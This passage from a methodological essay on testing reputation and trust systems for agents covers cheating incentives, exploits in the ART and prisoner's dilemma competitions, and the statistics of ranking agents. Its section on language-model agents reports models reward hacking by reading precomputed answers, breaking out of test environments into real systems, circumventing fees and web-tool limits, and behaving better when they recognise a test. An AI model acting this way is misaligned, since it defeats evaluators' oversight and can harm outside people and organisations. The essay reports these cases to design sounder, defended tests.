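The price of a new identity also affects when an attacker should stop being honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep its reputation and go on earning fees, or steal from its clients once and start again under a new name. In the simplest version of the model, where reputations barely change between rounds, cheating pays when

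one-time gain + value of the new identity − cost of switching > value of the old identity

To put their baseline settings in dollars, suppose an agent's reputation brings in $1,000 of clients' money each round. The agent can earn a 6% fee or steal 70%, and it values next round's income at 90% of this round's. Honest work is worth $60 / (1 − 0.9), or $600. Stealing brings in $700 at once. If switching identity costs $50 and the new identity attracts $10 of business a round, its future fees are worth about $5. Cheating is therefore worth $655, which is more than honest work, so the agent should cheat.

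An agent entrusted with $400 a round should stay honest, because honest work is worth $240 and cheating $235. The break-even point is about $446. Under these settings, a better reputation makes an agent more tempted to cheat, because the sum it could steal grows faster than the value of its future fees. This happens whenever

share it can steal > fee / (1 − weight on next round)

Here the right-hand side is 0.06/0.1, or 0.6, which is below 0.7. If the agent valued next-round income at 95%, the right-hand side would be 1.2. An agent can't steal more than 100%, so a better reputation would then always give it more reason to stay honest.

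A test that ends while every seller is still small could therefore show only honest behaviour, even if large sellers in that market would cheat. The organiser should let attackers build up the largest reputations the real market would allow, and try several prices for a new identity. The result also depends on whether the attacker knows when the game will end, because a reputation has no future value in an announced final round. Every GPT-4o seller in TruthMarketTwin said it would sell low-quality goods if the market were about to close.

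A deposit can make honest work the better choice. Suppose the agent must lock up 20% of the money it handles and loses this deposit if it cheats. Cheating with $1,000 is then worth about $455. If locking up the $200 costs the agent $6 a round, honest work is worth $540. But the deposit costs an honest agent a tenth of its fees, and in Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger deposit also leads honest agents to put in the same effort or less.

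This formula models an agent that calculates perfectly, and the GPT-4o sellers clearly did not behave like one. The simple version also assumes that a new identity never gains reputation, so these figures understate the incentive to cheat for an agent that could rebuild its reputation quickly. The formula is best used to choose which reputation sizes and identity prices to test.

### What to report

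The attacker's success rate alone can make a bad defence look good, because a buyer that never buys anything is never cheated. The organiser can judge the defence fairly by running each market with and without the attacker, and with and without the defence.

The first is the attacker's profit after costs, including accounts, deposits, bribed witnesses and honest work done to build a reputation. Reporting this for several budgets is more useful than reporting it for one. For example, readers learn much more from seeing both figures from Jain and colleagues' battles, 0.3% with one attempt and 11.4% with 15, than from seeing either alone.

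The second is the harm to honest agents. If honest sellers earn less with the defence switched on and no attacker present, the lost income is a cost of the defence. The organiser should report newcomers separately, since both the evidence gate and the deposit could affect them more than established sellers. If newcomers earn $100 without the defence and $70 with it, the loss may not show in an average over all sellers.

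The third is how well the system does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams built defences around the same model. Attackers succeeded against two teams at nearly the same rate, 8.5% and 8.8%. On ordinary requests, one team's defender gave a helpful answer at the first attempt 97.8% of the time and the other's 87.4%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary requests came from different scenarios and may have been put to earlier versions of the defences. Still, a ranking by security alone would have rated the two teams about equal.

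### The objection that adaptive tests are costly and hard to repeat

Both complaints are fair. Jain and colleagues' 945 battles took about 26,000 model calls and, by their estimate, 110 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The average battle lasted nearly seven minutes. A reputation test would cost more, because each attempt may require a whole simulated market with many buyers. An organiser can save money by running scripts and automated searches first, then using live attackers only on systems that withstand those attacks.

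Saving successful attacks and replaying them makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat, but it tests only whether a model resists those particular attacks. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful message sequences and replayed each one three times against each of three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Success also depended on which model the attack was developed against. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

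A new system may therefore resist a library of old attacks only because it differs from the systems they were made for. Replaying old attacks works better for checking whether a developer has fixed a known weakness, though one trial is not enough. An attack that works two times out of three will fail three times in a row about 4% of the time even if nothing has been fixed.

Replay is also more awkward in a marketplace, because a recorded seller might try to deliver an order that nobody has placed this time. The organiser can instead write down the plan behind a live attacker's successful attack, such as "deliver small orders until the score reaches 0.9, then cheat on the first large one", and add it to the scripts. The scripts then include attacks that a human author failed to think of.

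Exact scores will remain hard to reproduce, because companies update and withdraw the models that play the attacker. The organiser can keep the specification fixed and publish it with the results. After replacing the attacker with a stronger model, the organiser should retest the older systems against it. Otherwise a new system may score worse than an old one only because it faced a better attacker.

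## Preventing entrants from exploiting the test itself

An entrant can score well by outwitting the other agents or by *exploiting the test*, which means using features of the test environment that have nothing to do with the ability being measured. An organiser has to tell exploitation apart from good play, and the 2006 ART competition shows that one agent can do both at once.

The Southampton team's winning agent, IAM, used sound statistics to weight its rivals' opinions, which would help in any market where opinions differ in quality. It also fitted its spending to a constant in the simulator's error formula. This broke no rule, but it would be useless in a market with a different constant. The records of the final also contain thousands of opinions that nobody paid for, so either an entrant broke the rules or the software had a fault. A trust test should reward the statistical weighting.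 The organiser can make the fitted spending useless by changing the constant, and should fix whatever allowed the unpaid opinions and penalise any entrant that arranged them on purpose.

### How IAM fitted itself to the simulator

Teacy and colleagues based IAM's model of its rivals on the competition rules and the testbed's software. They assumed that a rival's expertise in an era took one of ten values, from 0.1 to 1, and that the rival spent a whole number of dollars, from 1 to 10, on each opinion. This gave 100 combinations, each with a starting probability of 1%. At the end of a turn, IAM compared the rival's opinion with the painting's true value and raised the probability of the combinations likely to produce an error of that size. The updating method would work in other markets, but the grid of combinations is specific to this game.

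IAM's spending rule came entirely from the game. The error formula given earlier, expertise + 0.5 / spending, produces these values:

| Spent on the appraisal | Typical error, best expertise (0.1) | Typical error, worst expertise (1) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 150% |
| $2 | 35% | 125% |
| $4 | 22.5% | 112.5% |
| $8 | 16.3% | 106.3% |
| $10 | 15% | 105% |

Raising the spending on an appraisal from $1 to $4 removes 37.5 percentage points of error, but the next four dollars remove only 6.25. Teacy and colleagues plotted the error curves, saw that they all flattened at about $4, and had IAM spend that sum on every appraisal, regardless of the agent's expertise. This rule of thumb was not an optimum. Spending $8 instead would cut a top expert's error by more than a quarter and the worst expert's by about 6%.

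The rule saved money. IAM spent about $5 per client on producing opinions, while the other four finalists spent between $10 and $18. These figures include spending on opinions produced for rivals. If IAM had spent as much per client as the lowest-spending of the other four, it would have paid about $7,600 more per game, roughly a quarter of its lead over the runner-up.

But the $4 figure depends on the constant 0.5. If the organisers had set it at 2, an appraiser would have needed to spend $16 to get equally close to its best possible accuracy. Spending $4 would have added 50 percentage points to its error instead of 12.5.

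The competition's organisers called such tuning a waste of research time. Deciding how much to spend on accuracy is still a real skill. An agent would show that skill by working out the constant from its own errors during the game, but IAM's developers could read the constant beforehand.

### Opinions that nobody paid for

Teacy and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every recorded opinion had cost its recipient $10, to see how much the unpaid opinions mattered. The table shows both sets of scores, in dollars per game.

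| Finalist | Official revenue | Official cost | Official profit | Revenue if all paid | Cost if all paid | Profit if all paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | 149,812 | 18,299 | 131,583 | 150,132 | 18,879 | 131,253 |
| Neil | 116,764 | 13,741 | 103,023 | 139,870 | 13,757 | 126,113 |
| Frost | 120,753 | 18,176 | 102,577 | 120,833 | 42,381 | 78,452 |
| Sabatini | 127,137 | 25,726 | 101,411 | 127,814 | 46,470 | 81,344 |
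| Joey | 111,985 | 19,506 | 92,479 | 133,417 | 19,506 | 113,911 |

Judging by the differences between the two versions, agents sent about 4,560 opinions a game without being paid. Nearly all of these went from Neil and Joey to Frost and Sabatini. Neil collected its fee for about 160 opinions a game and sent about 2,300 more for free. If agents had paid for every opinion, Frost and Sabatini would have finished in the bottom two places, and IAM would still have won, but by 4% instead of 28%.

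Teacy and colleagues stress that the recalculated scores may not be correct. If Neil and Joey sent opinions that nobody had ordered, it would be unfair to charge the recipients. Frost and Sabatini might also have ordered fewer opinions if each one had cost them $10.

Comparing the number of fees paid with the number of opinions delivered could have caught the problem during the first game. ART's rules allow a seller to take the fee and deliver nothing, but deliveries should never outnumber fees. A simulator that hands over an opinion only after the payment has gone through prevents the fault.

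### A repair that gave away rivals' expertise

Fixing one flaw in a test can give entrants another to exploit. One remedy for luck in ART was to give every appraiser the same set of expertise values, shuffled differently across the eras. No entrant then starts with better values than another, but each knows the whole set from seeing its own values.

Suppose there are three eras and an appraiser's own values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Once it has seen that a rival is excellent (0.1) in the first era, it knows that the rival's other two values are 0.5 and 0.9. One more observation shows which value belongs to which era. With ten eras, an appraiser that has measured a rival in nine knows the tenth value without buying an opinion.

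The shuffled set also lets agents detect some lies. If it contains the value 0.1 only once, a rival that claims top expertise in three eras must be lying about at least two of them. An agent that made this check would seem good at judging honesty, but it wouldn't have this advantage in a market where experts' abilities don't come from a shared list. The organiser could add a small random amount to each value after shuffling, but this would make the starting positions slightly unequal again.

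### Teams in the prisoner's dilemma tournament

Entrants can exploit a test's rules. In 2004 and 2005, researchers restaged Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which each entry plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other entry and the highest total score wins. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Unlike Axelrod, the new organisers let researchers submit more than one entry.

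*Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006) describes how a Southampton team, two of whose members co-wrote IAM, won with this rule. Their players could not talk to each other, so each opened with an agreed sequence of moves as a password. Helpers that recognised their leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Against strangers, helpers always defected. Over 200 rounds, a leader can earn about 1,000 points from each helper, compared with 600 from an ordinary cooperative opponent. A stranger can earn at most about 200 from a helper.

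In a trial tournament with 18 other strategies, the leader had four helpers and played tit-for-tat against strangers, copying the opponent's last move. It came first, averaging 2.57 points a round. An ordinary tit-for-tat player averaged 2.10 and came eleventh.

Random errors helped the team, though they might seem a good defence against coded signals. A leader with two helpers won 3.4% of the trial tournaments without errors and 80.4% when one move in ten went wrong. Errors set off rounds of retaliation between honest players, while team members who had recognised each other ignored the errors. Rogers and colleagues also designed the password so that their players could recognise it even with some moves wrong.

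*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, is a rival team's account of the 2004 and 2005 tournaments. The 2004 tournament had 223 entries, and Southampton's took the first three places. The winner scored 117,057 points, against 100,611 for the best entry outside a team. Slany and Kienreich suspected that Southampton controlled 112 of the entries, just over half, but were not sure that all of them worked together. By 2005 many others had copied the idea of entering a team. The organisers capped teams at 20 entries, and different teams took three of the top four places in the event without random errors. Slany and Kienreich's own team won overall.

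The pair had also tested the organisers in 2004 by submitting secret helpers in the name of an invented Romanian student. They used a free email account and added some deliberate spelling mistakes, and nobody seems to have noticed.

In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich's strategy came second by 1.2%. They suspected collusion because two low-ranked entries had cooperated with the winner while it defected. But the same two entries behaved similarly towards Slany and Kienreich's own strategy, which had no secret partners in that league, so the researchers concluded that their suspicion was most likely mistaken.

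Slany and Kienreich proved that no program can detect collusion in every case. They showed how to turn any program into a pair of strategies that collude, under their definition, if and only if the program eventually stops. A perfect collusion detector could therefore predict, for every program, whether it will stop, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. Their definition also counts a player that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, so even a perfect detector would not reveal whether entrants intended to collude.

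Because the tournament has a finite number of games, an organiser can rerun it without the entrants suspected of helping the leader and see whether the result depended on them. If the leader falls from first place to eleventh, its original rank was not due to its own strategy, whether or not anyone planned the help.

Language-model agents can use an odd phrase in a greeting as a password, with almost no effect on their scores. Southampton's 2005 code, by contrast, took 15 opening moves, and every one of them affected the score. Agents running on the same model might even recognise each other's style without an agreed phrase. Rerunning the market with different partners would reveal favouritism of either kind.

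### What language-model agents have done to tests

The people who programmed entries for the ART and prisoner's dilemma competitions decided how those entries would exploit the test, but a language-model agent can exploit the test without anyone having planned it.

Some agents attack the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and interfered with the timing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions to the security benchmark it was taking (Willison, 2026).

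Other agents go beyond the task without looking for the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and these affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

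The milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to what might happen in a simulated market. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. In a reputation test, though, an agent that got around a $1 fee could read every seller's record. An organiser who measured the use of reputation by counting purchases of these records would wrongly conclude that the agent had not used it.

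None of these tests included a reputation system, so an organiser can't use their rates to predict how often agents would exploit one. The tests do show that instructions alone don't reliably stop an agent from exploiting the test itself.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent can also distort a result by behaving well because it recognises the test. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test suite that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in three extreme scenarios. The model's written output showed many clear signs that it recognised the test in all three. Because the suite used many similar variants of these scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic did not publish the full results and did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

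Agents that recognise a trust test could distort its results substantially. Suppose a seller cheats on 20% of orders in a real market but recognises 80% of test markets and is always honest in those. It would then cheat on only 4% of orders across the test markets. Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test would correct only part of this error.

If the organiser publishes full transcripts and later models train on them, a buyer may remember that a seller with a certain name always cheats, and avoid that seller without judging the evidence. The organiser can detect this by giving the same name to an honest seller in a second run. Only a buyer that relies on the evidence will change its choice.

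### Choosing the best of many entries

Developers can improve a score without their agent doing anything unusual, by entering many versions and publishing the best result. Southampton did something similar in 2004, when it entered several teams whose leaders used different strategies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

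Suppose 27 versions of an agent are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will average about 10 points above their true level. In practice some versions really are better, so the best score is not all luck. As with an attacker's practice markets, the remedy is to have the developer choose one version and count only its score in new games. The results should also include the number of versions the developer tried.

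### Defences and what they cost

*Hidden parameters* would have dealt with IAM's $4 rule. The organiser publishes the form of the error formula and a range for its constant, say 0.2 to 2, and draws a new value for each game. An agent must then learn during play how much accuracy its money buys. This makes the game harder to win by reading the software, but it also tests the ability to estimate the constant, which an agent may do badly even if it judges its partners well. Entrants also find it harder to trace their own mistakes, though publishing the values after the competition helps.

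*Fresh scenarios* make it less likely that answers have leaked or that a model recognises the test, if they differ in more than names and prices. Anthropic's difficulty with Haiku 4.5 came from using many variants of too few situations. Writing new scenarios takes skilled work each time, and scores from different years are no longer comparable. An organiser can keep some old scenarios alongside the new ones. If a model does much better on the old set, it may have learned that set, or the new set may be harder.

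*Isolated scoring* means keeping the true values and the scoring program on a machine the agents can't access. The agents submit their choices and get back only what the rules allow. The organiser has to test the isolation as well as configure it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner was responsible.

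Isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web for a seller's reviews can't show how well it does so on a closed network. According to Anthropic, the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests. A market test could instead use a saved copy of the relevant websites, which would also give every entrant the same information.

*Log audits* find what the other defences miss, but rare violations are hard to spot. Willison quotes Anthropic's figure of six runs with incidents among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those logs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic used an automated search instead, but its first search left out a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, so it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet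 access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further cases as serious as the four. Few organisers could afford a search this large. Checking that payments match deliveries takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed ART's largest discrepancy.

An organiser can also stop a violation while it is happening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a trust test, each false alarm would end an honest agent's game, so the organiser has to decide beforehand whether a stopped game counts as a loss or starts again. Stopping whole programmes is more disruptive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some training and some of its security evaluations to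 make changes.

Publishing a rule in advance takes little effort and prevents the worst arguments. Before the 2004 tournament, Slany and Kienreich asked whether large teams were welcome, took the reply as encouragement, and submitted more than 10,000 copies of one helper. The organisers admitted only one copy, a decision that still puzzled the two when they wrote their account. By their estimate, the full group would have scored about 10 million points, nearly five times the Southampton winner's score.

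For a market like ART, a rule against exploiting the test might allow entrants to use the published rules, the source code and anything they learn from messages in the game. It might forbid them to read or alter the simulator's memory, obtain paid information without paying, or enter under more than one name. The rule should specify the penalty and who decides cases it doesn't cover, preferably an independent evaluator. A detailed list of forbidden acts also shows entrants what the organiser is monitoring, so the organiser can keep its detection methods private.

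### Should a trust test reward finding loopholes?

Slany and Kienreich defend their teams by pointing out that the call for entries allowed cooperating strategies. They also argue that cartels and secret organisations exist in real life and so belong in the model. This second argument has force for reputation systems, because attackers in a real market will not follow a competition's rules, and a system tested only against opponents that do may fail as soon as it opens. The tests of cheaters described earlier depend on attackers that open extra accounts and bribe witnesses.

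The argument applies only to loopholes that exist in the market the test is meant to represent. In most cases, an organiser can identify these by asking whether the same action would work in that market.

| Action | Would it work in the real market? | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| One owner secretly runs several sellers | Yes, if new identities are cheap | Give designated attackers a budget for it, and forbid it to ranked entrants |
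| An agent gets reports without paying | Only if the real payment system has the same fault | Repair the simulator, or keep the fault and report its effect |
| An agent notices that cheats always come last in the list | No | Shuffle the list and rerun the game, without a penalty |
| An agent reads the true values from the scoring program | No | Cancel the score and report the violation |

If a loophole is realistic but would dominate the results, the organiser can run separate competitions with and without it, as the 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournament did. Slany and Kienreich's team leader won the league that allowed teams. The strategy it used against strangers, OmegaTitForTat, came second in the single-entry league, where it played without helpers.

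If a score is cancelled because of a violation, the results should still report the violation. Someone about to give an agent a budget would want to know that it read the answers when it had the chance, even if it judged its partners well in the other games.

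## Running enough games against enough kinds of opponent

An entrant that plays fairly can still win by luck, or because the other agents happen to suit it. The 2006 ART final ranked five agents by their average profit over ten games of 60 turns. IAM won by a wide margin, but Neil, Frost and Sabatini took second to fourth place with averages within $1,612 of one another. Teacy and colleagues report these averages but not how much each agent's profit varied between games, so readers can't tell whether the order of the middle three reflects more than chance.

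### Luck in the 2006 final

Each finalist served about 1,200 clients in an average game, so lucky and unlucky appraisals largely evened out. But the simulator assigned each appraiser its ten expertise values only once per game, so luck in those values did not even out.

If the simulator picks each expertise value at random from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, as IAM's designers assumed, an appraiser's ten values average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between appraisers. In a game with five appraisers, the luckiest will typically average about 0.44 and the unluckiest 0.65. These values limit how accurate an appraiser can be, so the unluckiest can't get its typical error below about 65% of a painting's value, however much it spends. The luckiest can get down to about 44%, and its accuracy wins it more clients turn after turn. Each agent gets only one such draw per game, or ten in ten games,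 so expertise was probably the main source of chance in the final, and longer games would not have reduced it.

An organiser can allocate expertise more fairly by using the shuffled set described earlier, though this reveals something about rivals' expertise. Alternatively, the organiser can keep the random values and replay each game until every appraiser has held every set, which takes five games for five appraisers.

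In 2007 the organisers added 15 agents of their own, and the results were steadier. The larger population probably helped because each rival's luck counted for less. But an entrant's score also depended more on how the organisers had designed their agents.

### How many games a ranking needs

A standard formula gives the number of games each agent must play before a test can reliably separate two of them:

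games = 15.7 × (spread / gap)²

The *gap* is the true difference between the two agents' average scores, and the *spread* is the standard deviation of one agent's score from game to game. The 15.7 comes from the common conventions of an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap between equal agents (the 5% level). The formula treats the two agents' scores as independent.

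If the spread in the 2006 final was $20,000, which is only an assumption, the formula gives these numbers:

| Finalists compared | Gap in average profit | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | $28,560 | 8 |
| Second and fifth | $10,544 | 57 |
| Second and fourth | $1,612 | about 2,400 |

Ten games were enough to put IAM first, but far too few to rank the next three agents. Even with a spread of $5,000, it would take about 150 games to separate second place from fourth. The organisers could reasonably have declared a three-way tie, since the $1,612 gap between second and fourth is less than 2% of Neil's profit and few people choosing an agent would care about it. An organiser should decide beforehand on the smallest gap worth detecting, then calculate the number of games from that.

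Each game counts as one result, however many turns it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed a statistically "significant" difference, because one run per system can't show how much a system varies between runs. Treating the 60 turns of one ART game as 60 separate results would be a similar mistake, since every turn depends on the same draw of expertise. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole matches when it computes margins of error.

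### Giving entrants the same luck

Comparing agents within the same game can reduce the number of games, if good conditions for one agent are also good for the other. When *r* is the correlation between their scores, the formula becomes

games = 15.7 × (1 − *r*) × (spread / gap)²

If two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.8, separating second from fourth place takes about 480 games, compared with 2,400 if the scores are uncorrelated. But ART's appraisers compete for a fixed number of clients, so when one gains clients by luck, the others lose them. If this were the only link between the scores of five equal agents, the correlation would be −0.25 and about 3,000 games would be needed.

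The organiser can get a positive correlation by replaying a game with a different entrant in the same position. The Eurogame arena tested three simple algorithms this way, in 60 matches each. The games, random seeds, opponents and seats were the same for each algorithm.

Replays work less well when the opponents are language models, because the same starting position can lead to a different game. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games. In Survivor, where players vote each other out, the winner changed in 73% of replays with the same deals and the same models in the same seats. An organiser should therefore use a trial run to measure how closely the results of replays correlate before relying on them to reduce the number of games needed.

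### What language models add

Language models' results can vary between runs even when the environment is fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not remove this variation.

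Comparisons based on only a few runs can easily put the wrong agent first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares pairings of coding agents and models. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons based on three runs each. Detecting the largest differences in that study would take about 20 to 66 runs per pairing. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that detecting a typical published gap of 3.4 points between methods of improving agents takes 5 to 23 runs, depending on the benchmark.

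Games between agents can need many more repetitions than question-answering tests, where about five are often enough to steady scores. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) played ten small and medium-sized models against each other in five one-round games. The share of model pairs they could tell apart kept rising until about 150 repetitions. But more repetitions do not always produce a ranking. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100.

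Repeating a game with one prompt shows how much a model's play varies under that prompt, but not whether another wording would change the ranking. The organiser should write several prompts with the same meaning and test every entrant with all of them.

Model updates can change an agent even when its developer changes nothing. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a framework for continuously testing agents in games, therefore uses fixed model versions. It also counts an agent as a new entry whenever its scaffold changes. This second rule is supported by Bjarnason and colleagues' results, where the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

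Shared base models reduce the variety of opponents. Suppose 20 sellers run on one model and their behaviour has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging over them tells the organiser about as much as averaging over two unrelated sellers, because

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9

An organiser also cannot assume that models from one family behave alike. In the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or give way, Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared.

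The table sets out what to fix, what to vary and what to report.

| Source of variation | During the test | In the results |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, seats, order of offers | Vary, with the same draws for every entrant | Seeds and number of games |
| Model sampling | Fix the settings and repeat the games | Settings and spread between repeats |
| Prompt wording | Vary, with the same set for every entrant | Every wording and its scores |
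| Model version | Fix | Version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Scaffold | Fix, and treat any change as a new entry | Code, memory and limits on model calls |
| Opponents' base models | Vary | Which opponents share a model |

If a provider doesn't offer a fixed version of its model, the organiser can run the same small set of games at the start and end of the test. A clear difference in the results would suggest that the model changed in between.

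### Why the population matters

A trust model can be the best choice in one market and a poor one in another. In the earlier example, a buyer gained $5 from an honest seller, lost $10 to a cheat and could buy a perfectly accurate report for $1. Suppose one buyer deals with every seller it meets, while another always buys a report first and deals only with honest sellers. These are their average earnings per seller:

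| Share of honest sellers | Deals with everyone | Always checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$2.50 | $1.50 |
| 90% | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 95% | $4.25 | $3.75 |

The buyer that always checks wins in the first market and loses in the last. Its average over those two markets is $2.63, against $0.88 for the other buyer, so a combined score would hide the reversal. An organiser who tests only one market can unintentionally decide the winner, as with the choice of decision rule. Organisers should report a separate score for each population, including any that contains hostile agents.

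SocialGym has a similar case in Sheriff, a game where merchants may smuggle goods and offer bribes, and a sheriff decides whose bags to inspect. The smallest of the ten models, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in this game. As sheriff it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the others, so it barely distinguished between them. Inspecting most bags worked because eight of the other nine models smuggled goods in more than 60% of theirs. The model would probably do worse among honest merchants, since the usual rules make a sheriff pay for inspecting an honest merchant's bag.

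### The Concordia Contest: cooperating with strangers

The 2024 Concordia Contest, the largest competition of this kind for language-model agents so far, tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results.

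Every entrant ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams wrote only the scaffold. This kept richer teams from winning with a better model, but the ranking might not hold for other models. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A language model acting as "game master" decided what happened after each action.

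The organisers separated the rules of a situation from the *background population*, the agents they supplied to play alongside the entrants. They tested each entrant in two roles. In *resident* games, copies of the entrant outnumbered the background agents, which showed whether a cooperative group could cope with outsiders. In *visitor* games, background agents outnumbered the copies, so the entrant had to adapt to their habits.

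Teams could practise for two months on public scenarios, with one scored submission a day. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar background agents. The top five and a simple baseline called the rational agent then played one another.

The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

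| Agent | Elo with organisers' agents | Elo in the final | Place in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 4 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 |

Megamind led the first stage but finished last in the final, behind even the baseline, while cgcal went from fourth place to first. Chance may explain part of this. Megamind's 24-point Elo lead over cgcal in the first stage corresponds to winning only about 53% of their encounters, so the top five were close to a tie. In the final, cgcal's 128-point lead corresponds to winning about 68%. Smith and colleagues' Elo tables have no margins of error. Three other ranking methods produced the same top three in the final but put megamind fourth. All of them used the same games, so their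 agreement doesn't rule out luck.

The change of partners may also have mattered. Megamind watched its opponents and chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter them. The organisers based their background agents on familiar types, such as the naive altruist and the stubborn negotiator. These agents may have been easier to counter than other teams' best agents.

Unfamiliar scenarios seem to have made the test harder. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the evaluation, and Smith and colleagues say the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. Only five agents clearly outperformed the baseline, and the average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Much stronger models have replaced Gemma 2, so these scores are weak evidence about today's agents. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed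 the evaluation model during the contest, which made their earlier scores hard to use.

Two teams designed agents to recognise copies of themselves, which could help in resident games because most of the other players are copies. These agents finished only 20th and 23rd among the 26 in the table. Better self-recognition could still raise an agent's resident score without making it any better at judging strangers, which is a reason to report resident and visitor scores separately.

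### Cattle Trade: seven mixtures of opponents

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) varied the opponents more systematically. Its benchmark is a four-player card game in which players bid for animals at auction and make each other hidden offers, which may be bluffs. The study tested seven language models and three ordinary programs over 242 games. In the main test of opponents, six of the models each played against seven mixtures of the three programs.

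Gemini 3 Flash did best, winning 19 of its 28 games. Mixtures with two copies of TrackerAgent, a program that counts cards, were the hardest for the language models, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games against them. Mixtures with two copies of the cautious EconomyAgent were the easiest. Someone who tested the models only against the easy mixtures would have overestimated nearly all of them.

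But each model played each mixture only four times. An agent with an even chance of winning each game has a one-in-eight chance of winning all four or losing all four. The pattern across six models is therefore more convincing than any one model's result against one mixture.

Scores in this game also vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0 to over 10,000, with a standard deviation of 4,026. By the formula above, it would take about 250 games to distinguish it from a similarly variable agent that averages 1,000 points less. Müller and Müller suspect that the order of the cards matters more than where a player sits. Replaying each deck with the players in different seats would test this and make the comparison fairer.

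### When the choice of opponents matters little

Rankings do not always depend on which opponents a model faces. He et al. divided each SocialGym model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, then compared the model's win rate against each group with the rate predicted by its overall Elo rating. The two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. Recalculating a model's rating from one group of opponents at a time changed it by only 8 Elo points on average.

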